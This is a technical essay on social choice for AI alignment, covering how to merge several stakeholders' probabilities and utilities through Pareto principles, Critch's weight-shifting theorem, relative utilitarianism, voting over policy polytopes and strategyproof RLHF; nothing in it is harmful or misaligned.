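The obvious repair is to ignore unanimous preferences that depend on disagreement about probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto principle only to choices whose consequences depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. Society can then maximize expected utility without a dictator, using a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. With equal weights, society would give Ann and Bob's event a probability of 0.5 and turn down the bet.

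But a shared belief can be wrong in a way that an observer could detect. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 10 percent. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, see only their own, and put it back. An observer then asks each of them privately for the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Both answer 10 percent, so any average of their answers is also 10 percent. But someone who had drawn a black ball would have answered 90 percent, so the observer can infer that both drew white and that the number is certainly even.

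This example is also a problem for Mongin's suggestion, which he considers as a possible fix, that society respect unanimous preferences only if people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind them. If society maximizes expected utility, that rule requires it to adopt any probability judgment that everyone shares. The problem would disappear if Ann and Bob heard each other's answers, because each would realize that the other had drawn white.

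Mongin and Pivato call the general problem complementary ignorance. Suppose exactly one of three things, X, Y and Z, will happen. Ann has learned that it won't be X, and assigns 80 percent to Y and 20 percent to Z. Bob has learned that it won't be Y, and assigns 80 percent to X and 20 percent to Z. They have the same utilities, and a policy gives each of them 1 if X or Y happens and −1 if Z happens. Both think the policy has an 80 percent chance of success, so each expects a utility of 0.6. The rule of Gilboa and colleagues therefore requires society to approve the policy. But if Ann and Bob shared what they knew, they would see that Z is certain and the policy will fail.

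*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), the published version of Pivato and Tchouante's paper, points out that the planner could avoid this mistake. A planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted rule can also see which possibilities each person has ruled out. A geometric average of the probabilities handles this example correctly, because Ann's zero for X and Bob's zero for Y reduce both averages to zero, leaving only Z. The same calculation solves the urn problem if the observer knows each person's beliefs about both draws, not just the two answers of 10 percent.

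Mongin and Pivato propose leaving society's beliefs out of the theorem. They distinguish uncertainty where everyone agrees on the probabilities, such as a coin toss, from uncertainty where people disagree about them. In their preferred compromise, society respects unanimous preferences about the first kind, maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, and forms its own probabilities for everything else. This rule avoids both spurious unanimity and complementary ignorance because no formula links society's probabilities to those of individuals.

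The theorem also leaves open where those probabilities should come from. Mongin had criticized earlier proposals for this, but Pivato and Tchouante see it as a strength. They treat forming accurate beliefs as a problem about evidence and weighing people's interests as a problem of ethics, and they see no reason why one theorem should solve both. Their version of the Pareto principle applies only to events to which everyone assigns nearly the same probability. For example, Ann and Bob may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but both will give a probability close to 50 percent that its fifth decimal place is even. Such events are enough to show that society's utility must be a weighted sum.

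### Ruling out bets

A less drastic repair keeps every agreement that some shared belief could justify. Under no-betting Pareto, the criterion of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, one option beats another if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone whom the choice affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
- There is some single set of probabilities under which all of them would still prefer it.

Ann and Bob's policy fails the second condition. Ann would want it only if the event's probability were above two thirds, and Bob only if it were below one third.

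The criterion still allows people to share risks. In one of the paper's examples, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90 percent chance of success, but she won't risk $1 million of her own money. An investor who is indifferent to risk thinks the chance is only 30 percent, but that is enough to justify paying the $1 million for half of the $10 million profit. Both would still accept the deal if they agreed on 30 percent, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

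Checking the second condition requires people's utilities but not their beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that an option meets it exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, the option raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one state of the world. This test uses the weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem to detect bets. Ann and Bob's policy fails it because, with equal weights, the policy lowers the sum whether or not the event happens.

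The criterion is sensitive to possibilities that nobody takes seriously. Suppose we add a third state in which the policy gives Ann and Bob 10 each, and both are certain that this state won't occur. Their expectations haven't changed, but the policy now passes because a shared belief that this state is likely would justify it. We can prevent this by considering only probabilities that lie between those of the people involved. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler resist that restriction, arguing that if people disagree, some of them are wrong, and all of them might be.

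The result can also depend on how designers divide up decisions. Ann and Bob's policy combines two gambles, one that affects only Ann and one that affects only Bob. If a system judges the gambles separately, it will accept both, because the only person affected by each one wants it. The same system would have rejected the two gambles as a package.

No-betting Pareto also doesn't rank every pair of options. When an agreement fails the test, the criterion doesn't imply that an AI system should do the opposite, so a system that has to act still needs another rule.

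### People who consider several probabilities

The impossibility may arise only because the theorems assign each person a single exact probability for an event. Ann might think the event's probability is between 0.4 and 0.9. She then endorses a comparison only if it holds for every probability in that range, and otherwise withholds judgment, as people with several utility functions did in the extension of Harsanyi's theorem. Society can withhold judgment too.

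This helps if people's ranges overlap. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, summarizes a 2016 theorem by Danan and colleagues. It implies that a society that respects unanimous preferences can use only probabilities within the range of every person it gives positive weight. If Bob's range is 0.1 to 0.6, society can use 0.4 to 0.6 and give weight to both people. If his range is 0.1 to 0.3, society has to ignore one of them.

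Nakamura shows that the overlap doesn't help when people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In this model, person i gives each probability p an implausibility score cᵢ(p), which is zero for the probabilities that i finds most plausible. The person finds option f at least as good as option g if

expected utility of f under p + cᵢ(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p

for every p. A higher score makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so implausible probabilities have less influence. Nakamura proves that if society respects unanimous preferences and gives person i the weight αᵢ, society's own score must satisfy

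c₀(p) ≥ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

for every person and every p. Society's score has to be zero somewhere, and at that point everyone with a positive weight must have a score of zero too. So they must all share a most plausible probability. If Ann finds 0.60 most plausible and Bob finds 0.59 most plausible, society has to ignore one of them, even if each regards the other's number as almost as good.

The same impossibility follows from much weaker assumptions. Society need only defer to unanimous rankings of outcomes that are certain to occur, and let each person's judgment decide choices that affect only that person. The impossibility therefore doesn't depend on honoring bets between people, and a society that wants to avoid it must sometimes override people's forecasts about their own affairs.

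Agreement on beliefs doesn't rule out spurious unanimity either, if people withhold judgment. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think the probability of an event is between 0.2 and 0.8. Under a reform, Ann gains 30 units of utility if the event happens and loses 70 if it doesn't, and the reverse is true for Bob. At a probability of 0.8, Ann expects to gain 10, so she can't say the status quo is at least as good as the reform. Bob can't say so either, because he expects to gain 10 at a probability of 0.2. But the reform lowers their total utility by 40 whether or not the event happens.

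Kurata and Nakamura prove that if society must withhold a judgment whenever all its members do, it generally has to disregard all but one person's tastes, unless everyone shares one exact probability. They avoid the problem by applying the requirement only when people have the same tastes. Suppose the reform affects Ann and Bob in the same way, but Ann thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8 and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3. Society must then take seriously at least one probability between 0.3 and 0.6, such as 0.45, the average of Ann's lowest estimate and Bob's highest.

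### Shifting weight toward the better forecaster

All these repairs limit the ex ante Pareto principle. One can instead accept it in full and ask how an AI system would then have to behave. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the color. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the color correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this policy.

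No fixed weights lead to that policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, a robot that maximizes the weighted sum after seeing the cake splits it regardless of its color. Otherwise, it gives the same person the whole cake every time.

Every efficient policy still maximizes some weighted sum of what the stakeholders expect, but each expectation now rests on that person's own beliefs. Before the system observes anything, each person's expected utility is an average over possible observations, weighted by how likely that person thinks they are. The part of the plan that follows an observation o therefore has to maximize

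w P₁(o) E₁[u₁ | o] + (1 − w) P₂(o) E₂[u₂ | o],

where P₁(o) is the probability that Stakeholder 1 gave to o, and E₁[u₁ | o] is the utility that Stakeholder 1 expects once o has occurred. Stakeholder 1's influence is now proportional to w P₁(o) instead of w. Whoever predicted the observation better gains influence over everything the system does next. If both stakeholders have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal and the weights never move, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

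*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) compares this to Bayesian updating. The system acts as if it were unsure whether it is in the world Stakeholder 1 describes and should serve Stakeholder 1's values, or in the world Stakeholder 2 describes and should serve Stakeholder 2's values. Evidence for a stakeholder's beliefs about the world then also counts as evidence for their values. Critch acknowledges that many people would call this a category mistake, but it follows from efficiency alone.

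The rule can make the system abandon a good compromise. In the running example, C is worth 0.7 to both stakeholders. Suppose Stakeholder 1 gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 and Stakeholder 2 gives it 0.1. If the system answers A when it rains and B when it doesn't, each stakeholder expects 0.9, so both prefer this to "always C". But one of them will get 1 and the other 0, and the answer will depend on the weather, which has no bearing on the question.

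Small disagreements have the same effect if they persist. Suppose Stakeholder 1 gives rain a probability of 60 percent every day, Stakeholder 2 gives it 40 percent, and the system starts with equal weights. Each rainy day multiplies Stakeholder 1's relative weight by 1.5, and each dry day divides it by 1.5. The system abandons C once there have been three more rainy days than dry ones, or the reverse. After 60 rainy days and 40 dry ones, Stakeholder 1 has about 3,300 times as much weight as Stakeholder 2. If both learned from the record, their forecasts would converge and the weights would settle, but Stakeholder 2 would not regain the influence it had already lost.

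### Whether to hold people to the bet

Critch argues for shifting weights because the stakeholders would choose them. If a system's policy doesn't include the bet, there is another policy that both sides prefer. This matters when they could build separate systems instead. Critch and Russell worry that two countries will race to build competing military systems if they can't agree on how a shared AI should behave, so anything that makes sharing more attractive has value.

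The theorem also assumes that the stakeholders know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so their bet is more like an informed contract than a misunderstanding. This assumption limits where the theorem applies, since people who learn that others disagree often change their minds. Critch suggests that someone might give up some control over the system in exchange for another person's information. If the stakeholders pooled what they knew, they might have few disagreements left to bet on.

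However, no-betting Pareto excludes agreements like the cake policy. Alice would want the policy only if the probability of red were above two thirds, and Bob only if it were below one third, so no shared belief could justify it. The policy also guarantees a total utility of 30 instead of 40. And it ties people's influence over a system to their forecasting skill, so those with less access to information lose influence over matters unrelated to their forecasts.

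Consent makes a large difference here. Two governments that understand such a clause and sign it have some obligation to accept the result. But if the designers of a public assistant merely infer its users' beliefs and find a policy that everyone would have preferred in advance, the users haven't agreed to a bet. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler make a similar distinction in finance, where they find the case for restricting bets especially strong for institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds.

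Critch and Russell note that the agreement works only if the stakeholders remain willing to uphold it after the bets have settled, and the loser will then have a strong reason to renegotiate. Stakeholders may also misreport their beliefs to gain influence.

### Which beliefs end up in the merged behavior

Merging after optimization makes the system act on spurious agreements. Suppose a system can adopt Ann and Bob's policy or do nothing, the reference model is equally likely to do either, and β = 0.1. A model trained on the utility Ann expects adopts the policy 99.9 percent of the time, as does one trained on the utility Bob expects. Any lottery over the two models, or their geometric mixture, does the same. But a model trained on the average of their utilities, under any single set of beliefs, adopts the policy only 0.7 percent of the time.

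The geometric mixture still matches training on a merged reward, but that reward now averages two expectations that rest on incompatible forecasts. No later step can correct this from the finished models, because optimizing for each person separately has already mixed that person's beliefs with their values. We can infer from Ann's model that adopting the policy is worth 0.7 more to her than doing nothing, but a guaranteed gain of 0.7 would have produced the same model.

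Merging rewards before optimization avoids the problem only if the rewards describe outcomes. If Ann and Bob instead rate the options "adopt the policy" and "do nothing", each rating includes a forecast of that option's outcome. A designer who averages the ratings gets 0.7 for adopting the policy and commits to the bet before training begins. People who compare a language model's answers often judge them by what they expect to happen if someone follows the advice, so their ratings can have the same flaw.

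Designers may not be able to remove all forecasts from rewards. Mongin reports the objection that an outcome is never final, because it always has further uncertain consequences. If C is a plan for a new road, its value of 0.7 to Stakeholder 2 may depend on a guess about future traffic. Designers can still ask people about consequences closer to what they ultimately care about, which makes the ratings less likely to conceal disagreements about facts.

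A system that applies one set of beliefs to everyone's utilities will sometimes overrule people about their own lives, as when it refuses Ann's private gamble. This is easier to defend when the system has better evidence than Ann does. Otherwise, designers can use each person's forecast for that person's private choices and the system's beliefs for shared outcomes, but they would have to accept that two private choices can add up to a bet.

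The order of operations also matters when the system forms its beliefs. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, considers two experts on a possible disease outbreak. Alice assigns 90 percent probability to no outbreak and 10 percent to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak, but not how severe it is. If the experts update first and the system averages their new beliefs, mild and severe each get 50 percent. If the system averages their original beliefs and then updates, severe gets 91 percent. Averaging first takes into account that Alice thought an outbreak unlikely, which is a reason to trust her less.

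Yang proves that if the two orders must always give the same result, and the system must respect certain kinds of unanimity among the experts, it has to adopt a single expert's beliefs every time. In the example, averaging before updating seems better because it keeps the experts' track records. It shifts weight from Alice to Bob by the same formula as in Critch's theorem, but the weights apply only to their forecasts. A system that merges beliefs and values separately can therefore learn to rely more on Bob's predictions without giving less weight to what happens to Alice.

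The impossibility theorems imply that such a system must sometimes refuse something that everyone wants. It also needs separate information about what people believe and what they value, which their choices alone may not provide. Pivato and Tchouante note that the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. Someone who chooses a payment that arrives only if it rains may think that rain is likely, or may need the money more when it rains.

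## Utility scales and voting over policies

Even when stakeholders agree on the facts, adding up their rewards requires a common unit. Suppose we multiply all of Stakeholder 1's numbers in the running example by three, so that A is worth 3 to them, B is worth 0 and C is worth 2.1. This doesn't change their preferences, even between lotteries. But the totals are now 3 for A, 1 for B and 2.8 for C, so the merged choice changes from C to A. Any factor above 7/3 has the same effect, because it amounts to giving Stakeholder 1 more than 70 percent of the weight.

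Even perfect knowledge of people's preferences wouldn't determine how to scale one person's utilities against another's. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example in which Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that her preference is twice as strong as his. Alamdari and colleagues point out that systems that learn from behavior face the same problem. If a reward function explains a person's optimal behavior, the same function tripled explains it equally well. Rewards fitted to people's comparisons do have a scale, but it partly reflects how consistently each person chose, so a careful annotator can outweigh a hasty one who cares just as much.

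Stakeholder 1's best policy is "always A" regardless of the factor by which their rewards are multiplied, so tripling those rewards has no effect on a coin toss between the two favorites. This is an advantage of merging after optimization, but the geometric mixture lacks it if β is fixed. At β = 0.1, tripling Stakeholder 1's rewards raises A's probability from 11 to 73 percent and lowers C's from 79 to 27 percent. Tripling β for Stakeholder 1's policy would cancel the change, but designers can make that correction only if they have already decided which scale is right.

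### What each kind of comparison allows

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda et al., 2025) collects classic results on which aggregation rules designers can use, depending on how they can compare utilities across people. The results assume that society prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone strictly prefers it, and that society's ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities for those two.

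| What designers can compare across people | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who is better off, but not by how much | Maximize the lowest reward |
| Gains and losses, but not who is better off | Maximize a weighted sum |
| Both | Maximize the average, with an optional adjustment for inequality |
| Neither | No rule meets the conditions |

In the last case, Shilov and colleagues allow the ranking to depend on one more outcome, a benchmark that no one prefers to any other outcome. Designers can then score each option by multiplying people's gains over the benchmark, a rule named after the mathematician John Nash. If the benchmark is worth 0 to both stakeholders, C scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the coin toss scores 0.25, and A and B score 0. Tripling one person's rewards triples every score, so C still wins.

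However, the product is sensitive to the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is that the assistant gives no answer, which is worth 0 to Stakeholder 1 but −9 to Stakeholder 2. A now scores 1 × 9 = 9, while C scores 0.7 × 9.7, or about 6.8. A wins, even though it is worse for Stakeholder 2 than C, because Stakeholder 2 has more to lose from no answer.

The product also ranks a coin toss between A and B strictly above both when those are the only answers. Peitler (2024) rejects the product for that reason in *Rational Bargaining*, since no one who obeys the expected-utility axioms can prefer a lottery to all of its possible outcomes. Anyone who shares Diamond's intuition will count this ranking in the product's favor.

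### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues avoid comparing rewards between stakeholders by having them vote on policies, since tripling one stakeholder's rewards doesn't change how that person ranks the policies. There are too many policies to list, so the method measures ranks geometrically.

It describes each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. A person's expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so policies the person likes equally lie on a flat slice through the polytope. A policy's rank for that person is the share of the polytope's volume on the less preferred side of its slice.

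In the running example, the polytope is a triangle with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at its corners. "Always C" beats 70 percent of the triangle for each stakeholder, while the coin toss beats 36 percent. "Always A" beats everything for Stakeholder 1 and nothing for Stakeholder 2. Designers can apply several rules to these shares:

- **Borda count** adds up the shares. C wins with 1.4, against 1 for A and 0.71 for the coin toss.
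- **Approval** counts the people for whom a policy beats at least some threshold share. At 70 percent, both stakeholders approve of C. At 90 percent, no policy satisfies both, so the rule has to side with one of them. Plurality, the extreme case, counts only the people who get their best possible policy.
- **The proportional veto core** gives any group of stakeholders the power to veto a share of policies equal to the group's share of the population. Either stakeholder alone can block a policy if they prefer more than half of all policies to it. This rules out "always A", "always B" and the coin toss, but not C.
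- **Max-quantile fairness** makes the lowest share as high as possible. It chooses C, at 70 percent each.

If C were worth only 0.4 to each stakeholder, it would beat 40 percent of policies for each of them, and the coin toss would beat 58 percent. The Borda and max-quantile rules would then choose the coin toss, as ex ante aggregation with square roots did.

Alamdari and colleagues prove a guarantee for quantile fairness. However many stakeholders there are, some policy beats at least 1/e of all policies, or about 37 percent, for every one of them. The polytope's center of gravity is always such a policy, because any flat cut through a convex solid's center of gravity leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. In the running example, this policy gives each answer a probability of one third and beats 46 percent of policies for each stakeholder. It doesn't depend on anyone's preferences,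 so it is only a fallback, and the max-quantile rule searches for a better policy.

No higher guarantee is possible. If there are many answers and each has one stakeholder who wants only to avoid it, even the best policy beats only about 37 percent for whoever fares worst. (The paper's own example has each stakeholder want a different answer, but in that case a policy that gives every answer equal probability beats about 63 percent for everyone.)

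Beating most policies may also mean little, because most policies are mediocre. Suppose an assistant chooses between A and B in 1,000 equally common situations, and a stakeholder gets 1 when it picks their favorite and 0 otherwise. Nearly all policies then give the stakeholder an average close to 0.5, and one that gives 0.55 beats more than 99.9 percent of all policies. A policy can therefore be at a high quantile for a stakeholder and still pick their favorite only slightly more than half the time.

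### Which rules are hard to compute

Designers can find a policy in the proportional veto core efficiently if they have a routine for estimating volumes. Each of the n stakeholders in turn cuts off the part of the polytope they like least, about 1/n of the original volume, and the algorithm picks the policy with the highest total reward from what remains. Comparing total rewards brings back the scale problem unless designers normalize the rewards first. The max-quantile rule is also practical. For any target share, a linear program checks whether some policy reaches the target for everyone, and a binary search finds the highest target that works.

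The plurality winner is much harder to find. If every pair of conflicting stakeholders faces a situation in which only one of them can get their way, a policy can be perfect for everyone in a group only if no two members conflict. Finding the plurality winner then means finding the largest group without conflicts, which is a famously hard problem. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the maximum number of votes, where n is the number of stakeholders, or roughly 1 percent when there are 10,000.

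Finding the winning policy under approval voting is NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8. It is easy for thresholds up to 1/e, because there is always a policy that everyone approves. The paper leaves open how hard it is to find the winner under the Borda rule, but shows that if every stakeholder prefers a policy to at least a share q of all policies, its Borda score is at least q times the maximum.

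Alamdari and colleagues ran all these voting rules on a small test problem, despite worst-case hardness. Each rule took less than ten minutes, after up to two hours of sampling random policies. They say that going beyond thousands of stakeholders, situations and actions will require better algorithms. A language model has far more than thousands of possible answers, so its designers would probably have to hold the vote over a short list of answers.

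### The warehouse experiment

The test problem has five warehouses, each of which is normal, at risk or having an incident. At each step, the system can inspect one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. Any uninspected warehouse that is normal or at risk gets worse with a probability between 50 and 80 percent. Each simulated stakeholder, or agent, cares about certain warehouses and loses reward when they have incidents. Alamdari and colleagues multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of agents.

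They ran one version with five agents, each caring about a different warehouse, and another with ten agents, each caring about a random set. To score the results, they rescaled each agent's expected reward so that 0 was the worst any policy could give that agent and 1 was the best. The Gini index measures inequality in these scores and is 0 when all agents do equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the scores, so higher is better. The figures are averages over ten random instances:

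| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

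The raw sum did worst with five agents, where one of them had almost no influence on the result. It did better with ten, perhaps because agents with large and small factors often cared about the same warehouses. The max-quantile rule produced the most equal results in both versions, but with ten agents its Nash welfare was slightly lower than that of the other voting rules. The gap of about 0.03 is only slightly larger than the standard errors of about 0.02.

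The design puts the raw sum at a severe disadvantage because that sum included random factors that could differ by as much as 20 to 1 with five agents and 40 to 1 with ten, while the scoring removed them. The experiment shows that summing rewards on arbitrary scales can go badly wrong, but not that voting is the best remedy. It didn't test the obvious alternative of summing the rescaled rewards, even though the scoring already required calculating them. Maximizing that sum might also have neglected a warehouse that was hard to protect, since summing doesn't favor equal outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the gap it would have closed.

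### Adding up normalized rewards

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) name this alternative and defend it axiomatically. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, then adds them up. The original numbers in the running example already have this form. If someone triples Stakeholder 1's numbers, dividing by the new range of 3 restores them, and C wins again. Normalizing also stops people from gaining influence simply by reporting enormous numbers, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes.

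The defense starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimity, avoid a dictator, and satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This last condition requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly weaken it so that society's ranking can also reflect how strongly people prefer one option to another.

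Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, explains why this is reasonable, using an example with the same form as the table of answers A, B and C. Under Arrow's condition, society must rank the compromise in the same place whether both people value it at almost 1 or almost 0. Relative utilitarianism allows society to rank it first when they value it at almost 1 and last when they value it at almost 0, which seems reasonable.

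Relative utilitarianism merges rewards before optimization, and arbitrary utility scales affect it no more than they affect a coin toss between stakeholders' favorite policies. The scale problem is therefore an objection to summing raw rewards, not to merging first. The voting rules don't support separate optimization either, because they also depend on how much each stakeholder values C.

### The options that set the scale

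The weakness of relative utilitarianism is that each stakeholder's best and worst options determine their weight. Suppose someone adds answer E, worth −2 to Stakeholder 1 and 0 to Stakeholder 2. C is better than E for both, so nobody would choose E. Adding E still changes the range of Stakeholder 1's utilities, which now runs from −2 to 1, so after normalization C is worth 0.9 to them and B is worth 0.67. The totals are now 1.67 for B, 1.6 for C and 1 for A, so the system switches from C to B.

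According to Gonczarowski and Segev's *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this sensitivity. They propose measuring each person's range only over efficient options, which excludes E and restores C. But their rule still depends on which efficient options exist. If A becomes unavailable, C is Stakeholder 1's best remaining option and Stakeholder 2's worst, and B is the reverse. B and C then each have a normalized total of 1, so the rule is indifferent between them, although C was well ahead when A was available.

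Designers must also decide whether to normalize utilities over the options at hand or over everything that could ever be an option. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss an example of a choice between two outcomes for five children. One outcome gives four of them 1,001 toys each and lets the fifth die of an illness. The other gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If we normalize over these two outcomes alone, an extra toy counts as much as a life, and letting the child die wins by 4 to 1. If we also include outcomes in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy counts for almost nothing and the cure wins.

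Relative utilitarianism can normalize each person's utilities over the available options or over all possible options, and Peitler and Schlag prove that both versions follow from Arrow-style conditions. In the first version, adding or removing an option can change how society ranks the rest, while in the second, preferences about unavailable options can affect the choice.

For an AI system, normalizing over the available options would mean rescaling rewards separately for each prompt. A stakeholder who barely cares about a prompt would then have as much influence over it as one with a great deal at stake. *Statistical normalization methods* shows that normalizing this way can also produce cycles. Suppose 40 percent of stakeholders rank three plans Z, Y, X from best to worst, 30 percent rank them X, Z, Y, and 30 percent rank them Y, X, Z. When only two plans are available, normalization reduces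 to a majority vote, so Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z.

Normalizing each person's reward over whole policies avoids these problems within one environment, because it lets a stakeholder have more at stake in some situations than in others. But designers still have to decide which policies count as possible. If they include disastrous policies that no one would deploy, people who especially fear those disasters lose influence over ordinary decisions, as Stakeholder 1 did when E was added.

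Voting by volume also depends on the list of options. Suppose the designers add B′, a rewording of B that is worth the same as B to both stakeholders. Adding B′ doesn't change either stakeholder's best or worst option, so relative utilitarianism still chooses C. But policies that favor Stakeholder 2 now fill more of the polytope. "Always C" beats 91 percent of policies for Stakeholder 1 and only 49 percent for Stakeholder 2. To even out these shares, the max-quantile rule now selects a policy that answers B or B′ about 26 percent of the time. Almost any answer from a language model can be reworded in many ways, so designers would need a principled way to group rewordings before voting.

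Scaling everyone's utilities to the same range favors people who see most options as either very good or very bad. Suppose Stakeholder 1 gives half of all answers a 1 and the other half a 0, while Stakeholder 2 rates one answer 0, one answer 1 and everything else between 0.45 and 0.55. Stakeholder 1 then decides nearly every question where their own ratings of the answers differ. *Statistical normalization methods* recommends equalizing the variance of people's utilities instead, which would give Stakeholder 2 more weight. But the variance depends on how heavily each option counts, so rewordings can affect it too.

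The heart transplant study described earlier involved a similar choice. It rescales each stakeholder's list of weights to the same geometric length before averaging, but mentions making each list sum to one as an alternative. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about urgency, and another cares equally about urgency and expected survival. Urgency is then 2.4 times as important as survival in the average if the lists have equal geometric lengths, and 3 times as important if they have equal sums.

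When people's gains have a common unit, normalizing discards it. Peitler and Schlag imagine a firm that can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The single price is worth $18,750 more to adults as a group and $7,500 less to students, so it gives the larger total benefit in dollars. With equal numbers of students and adults, relative utilitarianism favors separate prices, because it counts each group's benefit as a share of what that group would gain if the product were free. A dollar of benefit to students then counts about six times as much as a dollar to adults. That may be right if students are much poorer, but the calculation uses no information about anyone's income.

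## Drawing a stakeholder's policy at random

Under random dictatorship, a system picks one stakeholder at random and follows that person's favorite policy. This is the purest form of merging after optimization, because it uses only each stakeholder's finished policy. Apart from the fairness of lotteries, the main argument for it is that it is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, stakeholders gain nothing by tripling the rewards they report, because that doesn't change which policy ranks highest for them.

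### Honest and dishonest reports

Suppose the system picks one of two stakeholders at random, with equal odds. When it picks Stakeholder 2, Stakeholder 1's report has no effect. When it picks Stakeholder 1, it does whatever Stakeholder 1 reported as best, so a false report can't lead to anything they like more. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that honesty is best even for people who don't know their odds of being picked, provided the designers fix those odds in advance. If people who reported stronger feelings got better odds, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

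Random dictatorship also limits what a group can gain by coordinated lying. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that under this rule, a group that makes up 30 percent of the population can't raise its favorite answer's probability above 30 percent, whatever its members claim.

Adding up reported rewards offers no such protection against lying. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two labelers, the people whose comparisons train the system. Labeler 1 values only one feature of an answer, and Labeler 2 values only a different one. Answer P has half a unit of each feature, while answer Q has three quarters of a unit of Labeler 1's feature and none of Labeler 2's. If both report honestly, P has the higher total, 1 to 0.75, and Labeler 1 gets 0.5. If Labeler 1 pretends to dislike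 Labeler 2's feature as much as Labeler 2 likes it, P's total falls to 0.5 and Q wins. Labeler 1 then gets 0.75 and Labeler 2 gets nothing. A similar lie works against a system that maximizes the lowest reported reward.

One dishonest labeler can also ruin the result for everyone. In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, a labeler claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, because the only answer with that feature also has a little of something the labeler wants. The system then chooses that answer, which is nearly worthless to everyone, including the dishonest labeler.

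These lies require some knowledge of how the system combines reports and what other people want. Most paid annotators probably have neither, but an organized group could acquire both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, and that developers should design data collection to account for this.

### What strategyproofness costs

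Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that never choose an option if there is another that everyone prefers. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) points out that the theorem assumes nobody is indifferent between two options. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) shows that, with at least three voters and three options, the theorem holds even if every voter either cares only about their favorite or is nearly indifferent between their top two and much prefers both to the rest.

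The efficiency condition in Gibbard's theorem is weak enough to allow a coin toss between A and B even when both stakeholders would prefer C to the toss. The toss satisfies the condition because no answer is better than A for both stakeholders, and none is better than B for both.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible total reward. Their worst case is the running example with more people and a better compromise. Each labeler has a different favorite worth 1, all share a second choice worth almost 1, and everything else is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total reward of almost k, while any one person's favorite has a total of about 1. If rewards are never negative, random dictatorship with equal odds has the best worst-case guarantee of any strategyproof rule. It always delivers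 at least 1/k of the best possible total, because each labeler has at least a 1/k chance of getting their best outcome.

Designers can avoid this limit if they make assumptions about what people want. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating how much each labeler values each feature, taking the median for each feature, and optimizing one policy for those medians. Someone whose value is above the median can't move it by reporting a higher one. The method is strategyproof if the designers know the reported values exactly and the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. With limited data, a labeler may still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each labeler provides more comparisons. This method merges values before optimization, so designers who want honest reports don't have to merge policies.

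### Measuring each person's gains and losses

Wojtowicz and colleagues developed a model to compare how different rules affect each person. In the model, each query has two possible answers, and each answer is described by a list of features. A person's preferences are a list of weights, one for each feature, and an answer's worth to that person is the weighted sum of its features.

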